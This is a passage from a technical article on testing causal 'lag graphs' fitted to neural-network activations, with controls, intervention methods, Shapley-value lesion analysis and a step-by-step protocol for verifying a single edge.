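Most of the high score for m came from the imposed voltage, which alone gave 0.976. The hidden state added information, but the dynamics were still wrong. The researchers also applied the procedure to the true system rewritten in other coordinates and obtained R² values of 0.995 and 0.970, so the procedure can recognise correct dynamics.

The equation explains part of the gap. An error e in a gate contributes −e/τ to the error in its rate of change. If e is 0.01, this contribution has magnitude 0.002 per millisecond when τ is 5 milliseconds and 0.05 per millisecond when τ is 0.2 milliseconds. Error in the fitted dynamics can add to this contribution or cancel it, so two models with equally accurate states can have very different dynamics.

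The edges of a lag graph describe how one state leads to the next, so they are more like rates of change than states. Accurately reconstructing the activations is therefore poor evidence that the edges are correct.

A rollout is a more demanding test because the model has to predict many steps from its own earlier predictions, as in the zebrafish study. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas et al., 2026) compared both tests on a simulated system with known hidden states. Reconstruction accuracy stayed near its maximum even when the model failed to recover those states, while rollout accuracy closely followed how well the model recovered them. The rollouts included new interventions, whose effects a model is likely to get wrong if it has learned only the usual sequence of states.

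### Agreement across seeds and samples

Researchers often repeat a fit with another random seed or on another sample of texts and keep the edges that reappear. This removes many edges that appear by chance. In the base-rate example, suppose each half of the recording still gives an 80% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, with independent errors. Requiring an edge to appear in both halves leaves 0.64 × 495 ≈ 317 true edges and 0.0025 × 9,405 ≈ 24 false ones. This raises precision from 46% to 93% but keeps 79 fewer true edges.

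Systematic errors remain, since a false edge from a hidden driver reappears in every sample.

Different seeds can also agree on the wrong dynamics. Zang and colleagues trained five models with three hidden dimensions, and all five were wrong to almost the same degree. Their average prediction error was 0.4546, with a standard deviation of 0.0004 between seeds. The R² for the rate of change of m was 0.271, with a standard deviation of 0.006.

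Retraining the network itself is a different test. Two language models trained from different seeds need not use the same neuron for the same purpose, so a real edge between two neurons in one model may have no counterpart in the other.

### Three controls

The first control, shuffled time, pairs the source's series from one document with the target's series from another. Any edge between them is then false, but each series keeps its own persistence, which can produce chance correlations. Scrambling the steps within a series would destroy that persistence. With a 5% false-alarm rate, this control would yield about 495 of the 9,900 possible edges, so if the real data had yielded 866, more than half could be due to chance. Like the shuffled text of Luo and colleagues, this control can't detect false edges that come from a shared context.

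Shuffling can also show whether a method uses its own measurements. Redden and colleagues scrambled the influence signals from which Causal-INSIGHT builds its graph. The edge scores fell sharply on simulated brain-imaging data with many variables but only slightly on a ten-variable system, where much of the original score therefore did not depend on the signals.

The second control is a randomly initialised network with the same architecture, run on the same texts. If its fitted graph has a similar number of edges and distribution of lags to the trained network's graph, the method has probably not found anything that training produced. An edge in the untrained network isn't necessarily false, since random weights also transmit signals. Individual units don't correspond between the two networks, so the comparison has to be between whole graphs.

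*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) used related controls with a network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, but only 175 when noise replaced its view of the game and 129 when its weights were shuffled. A player that chose actions at random averaged 148. Shuffling the weights has the advantage of preserving their distribution.

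The third control is a fit to the text alone, which would also show whether the edges that Song and colleagues found reflect anything beyond patterns in the text. One can make the series for this fit by replacing each feature's activation at a token with its average activation for that word across the corpus. The new series keep the order of the words but contain nothing that the network carried from one token to another. The text determines every activation, so a powerful enough model of the text could predict them all. The fitted model should therefore be the same size as the one for the real activations. The voltage-only score in the Hodgkin–Huxley study served the same purpose as this control.

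### Intervening on a fitted predictor

Interventions test the claimed effect directly, but it matters what the experimenter intervenes on. Causal-INSIGHT works on a model trained to forecast the series. It sets one variable at one time step to an extreme value, usually its maximum, and measures

S(i→j, t) = |forecast of j at t after the change − original forecast of j at t|.

The largest value of S over time gives the strength of the edge, and the time when it occurs gives the lag. The method keeps only the stronger direction for each pair, so it can't represent feedback between two units.

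To choose the number of edges without a reference graph, the method ranks the candidates by strength and minimises a score called Qbic,

Σⱼ [n log(MSEⱼ) + λ kⱼ log(n)].

Here n is the number of predicted time steps, kⱼ is the number of sources for target j, and MSEⱼ is the forecasting error when the model can use only those sources. Redden and colleagues set λ to 0.4. With 1,000 steps, an additional edge then improves the score if it reduces the target's error by only about 0.28%.

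On 28 simulated brain-imaging datasets, the graph that Qbic chose had an F1 score averaging 91% of the best candidate's. On 50 synthetic datasets, applying Causal-INSIGHT to the forecasting model CausalFormer mainly improved the lags. Compared with CausalFormer's own method, it raised the precision of delay by a median of 0.30, while the median gain in F1 was 0.014 and not statistically significant.

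All these interventions change the forecasting model, not the system that produced the data. In the hidden-driver example, a forecaster trained on a and b uses a to predict b, so changing the value of a changes the forecast. Including the false edge also reduces the error by 64%, far more than Qbic requires. Redden and colleagues describe their graphs as dependencies within the predictor and interpret them causally only under assumptions such as the absence of hidden drivers. With a trained network, one can overwrite the activation in the network itself, which requires no such assumptions.

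### When single interventions mislead

Even interventions on the real network can be misleading if they change only one component at a time. Fakhar and Hilgetag studied a game-playing network, produced by simulated evolution, that had only 19 neurons and 51 connections. They removed each neuron and each connection in turn and measured the average score.

Lesioning neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion, but removing neuron 0 entirely had almost no effect. Neuron 0 represented taking no action. An input neuron excited it, and the self-connection suppressed it. Without the self-connection, neuron 0 became overactive and the player froze. Removing the excitatory input as well restored performance.

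To account for such combinations, the researchers estimated Shapley values, which average a component's contribution over many sets of other lesions. A simplified version has two connections and a score of 1 for normal play and 0 for freezing:

| Connections present | Score |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| Excitatory input only | 0 |
| Self-connection only | 1 |
| Neither | 1 |

Removing only the excitatory input changes nothing, so it appears to have no role when lesioned alone. Its Shapley value is the average of its contributions without the self-connection (0 − 1 = −1) and with it (1 − 1 = 0), or −0.5. The self-connection's value is +0.5. In the full network, the researchers sampled about 70,000 combinations of lesions, and the two connections again had values of opposite sign.

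Single lesions that lowered the score more also tended to change the correlations between neurons more. But these changes in correlation were unrelated to the Shapley values, so the agreement between the two measures reflected a limitation they shared and did not confirm the single-lesion results.

The study measured contributions to the game score, not the effect of one neuron on another at a given lag. For a lagged edge, the equivalent problem is a backup route that becomes active when the source is silent, or a second unit that cancels the source's effect. Shapley values are also calculated partly from many heavily damaged networks, which may behave differently from the intact one. A single large intervention calls for similar caution. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* points out that a perturbation may force a brain into a state that doesn't occur naturally.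 In an artificial network, small changes and activation values taken from other texts reduce this risk.

A unit's activity does not reliably indicate its importance. In *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) perturbed several sites at once in artificial networks. They concluded that activity and importance differ because of what later units do with the signal.

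### Interventions that make hidden states identifiable

Interventions can also help to fit a model, as well as test it. Tolle and colleagues use a state-space model,

x(t+1) = m(t) ⊙ g(x(t)) + B u(t) + noise,

where x is the hidden state, u is the experimenter's input, and B determines which hidden variables it reaches. The entries of m are 0 for variables under intervention and 1 for the others, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. An intervention therefore cuts a variable off from its past.

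Recordings made while an experimenter fixes one variable can distinguish a hidden state with entries z₁ and z₂ from one with entries u₁ = z₁ + z₂ and z₂. If the experimenter sets z₁ to 3, z₁ no longer depends on the past. The sum u₁ becomes 3 + z₂, which still depends on the past through z₂, so neither variable in the second description is cut off from its past.

Interventions provably determine the hidden variables up to their order, scale and zero point if, for every pair, some intervention affects one and not the other. With eight hidden variables, intervening on three well-chosen sets of them is enough to meet this condition. The proof also assumes Gaussian noise in every direction of the hidden state, which a trained network usually lacks. It further assumes that interventions fully override the variable's past.

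In a simulated system with two stable states, the accuracy of the recovered hidden states rose from near chance with no interventions to near its maximum with about 600. Varying the size of the interventions helped more than varying their timing. The researchers also fitted the model to recordings from a macaque and from a person with epilepsy during electrical stimulation. For a stimulation site absent from the training data, its rollouts had an accuracy of 0.71, compared with 0.37 for a linear version. That site was only 3.5 millimetres from one in the training data. The researchers did not test the method on trained artificial networks, where precise interventions are much easier.

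### A test protocol for one edge

Suppose a fitted model contains an edge of strength 0.3 from unit j in layer 3 to unit i in layer 6, at a lag of four tokens. An experimenter with access to the network can test this edge as follows.

1. **Write down the claim.** Specify the units, lag, sign and strength, the type of text, and whether the text is fixed or generated. Also specify whether the effect is direct or may pass through other recorded units.
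2. **Check the wiring.** The architecture must permit an effect between these layers at this lag.
3. **Choose new texts.** They should be of the same type as those used for the fit but not overlap with them.
4. **Run each text twice.** In the second run, change unit j at one position by a small amount δ within its normal range, and leave the text unchanged.
5. **Measure the whole response.** Divide the change in unit i by δ at every lag from 0 to 20. If the claim is right, the average should be about 0.3 at lag 4. A clear effect at lag 6 instead means that the edge is real but its lag is wrong.
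6. **Test comparison units.** Make equally large changes to other units in layer 3 that correlate with unit i but have no claimed edge to it.
7. **Separate direct from indirect effects.** Repeat the altered run while holding the other recorded units at their original values. An effect that disappears passed through one of them.
8. **Vary the intervention.** Use both signs, several sizes and values taken from other texts. Then silence likely backup units and repeat the test.
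9. **Report the results separately.** State whether there is an effect, how far off the lag was, and how far off the strength was.

Repeating a run gives the same result, so the uncertainty comes from differences between texts. If the effect varies across texts with a standard deviation of 0.5, 400 texts give a standard error of 0.025, small enough to distinguish a mean effect of 0.3 from zero.

To estimate the precision of the whole graph, one can apply the protocol to a random sample of its edges. If 46 of 100 pass, the estimate is 46%, with a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Estimating how many real edges the method missed takes more work. In the base-rate example, only 99 of the 9,034 unreported pairs are real edges, so a random sample of 100 would contain about one.
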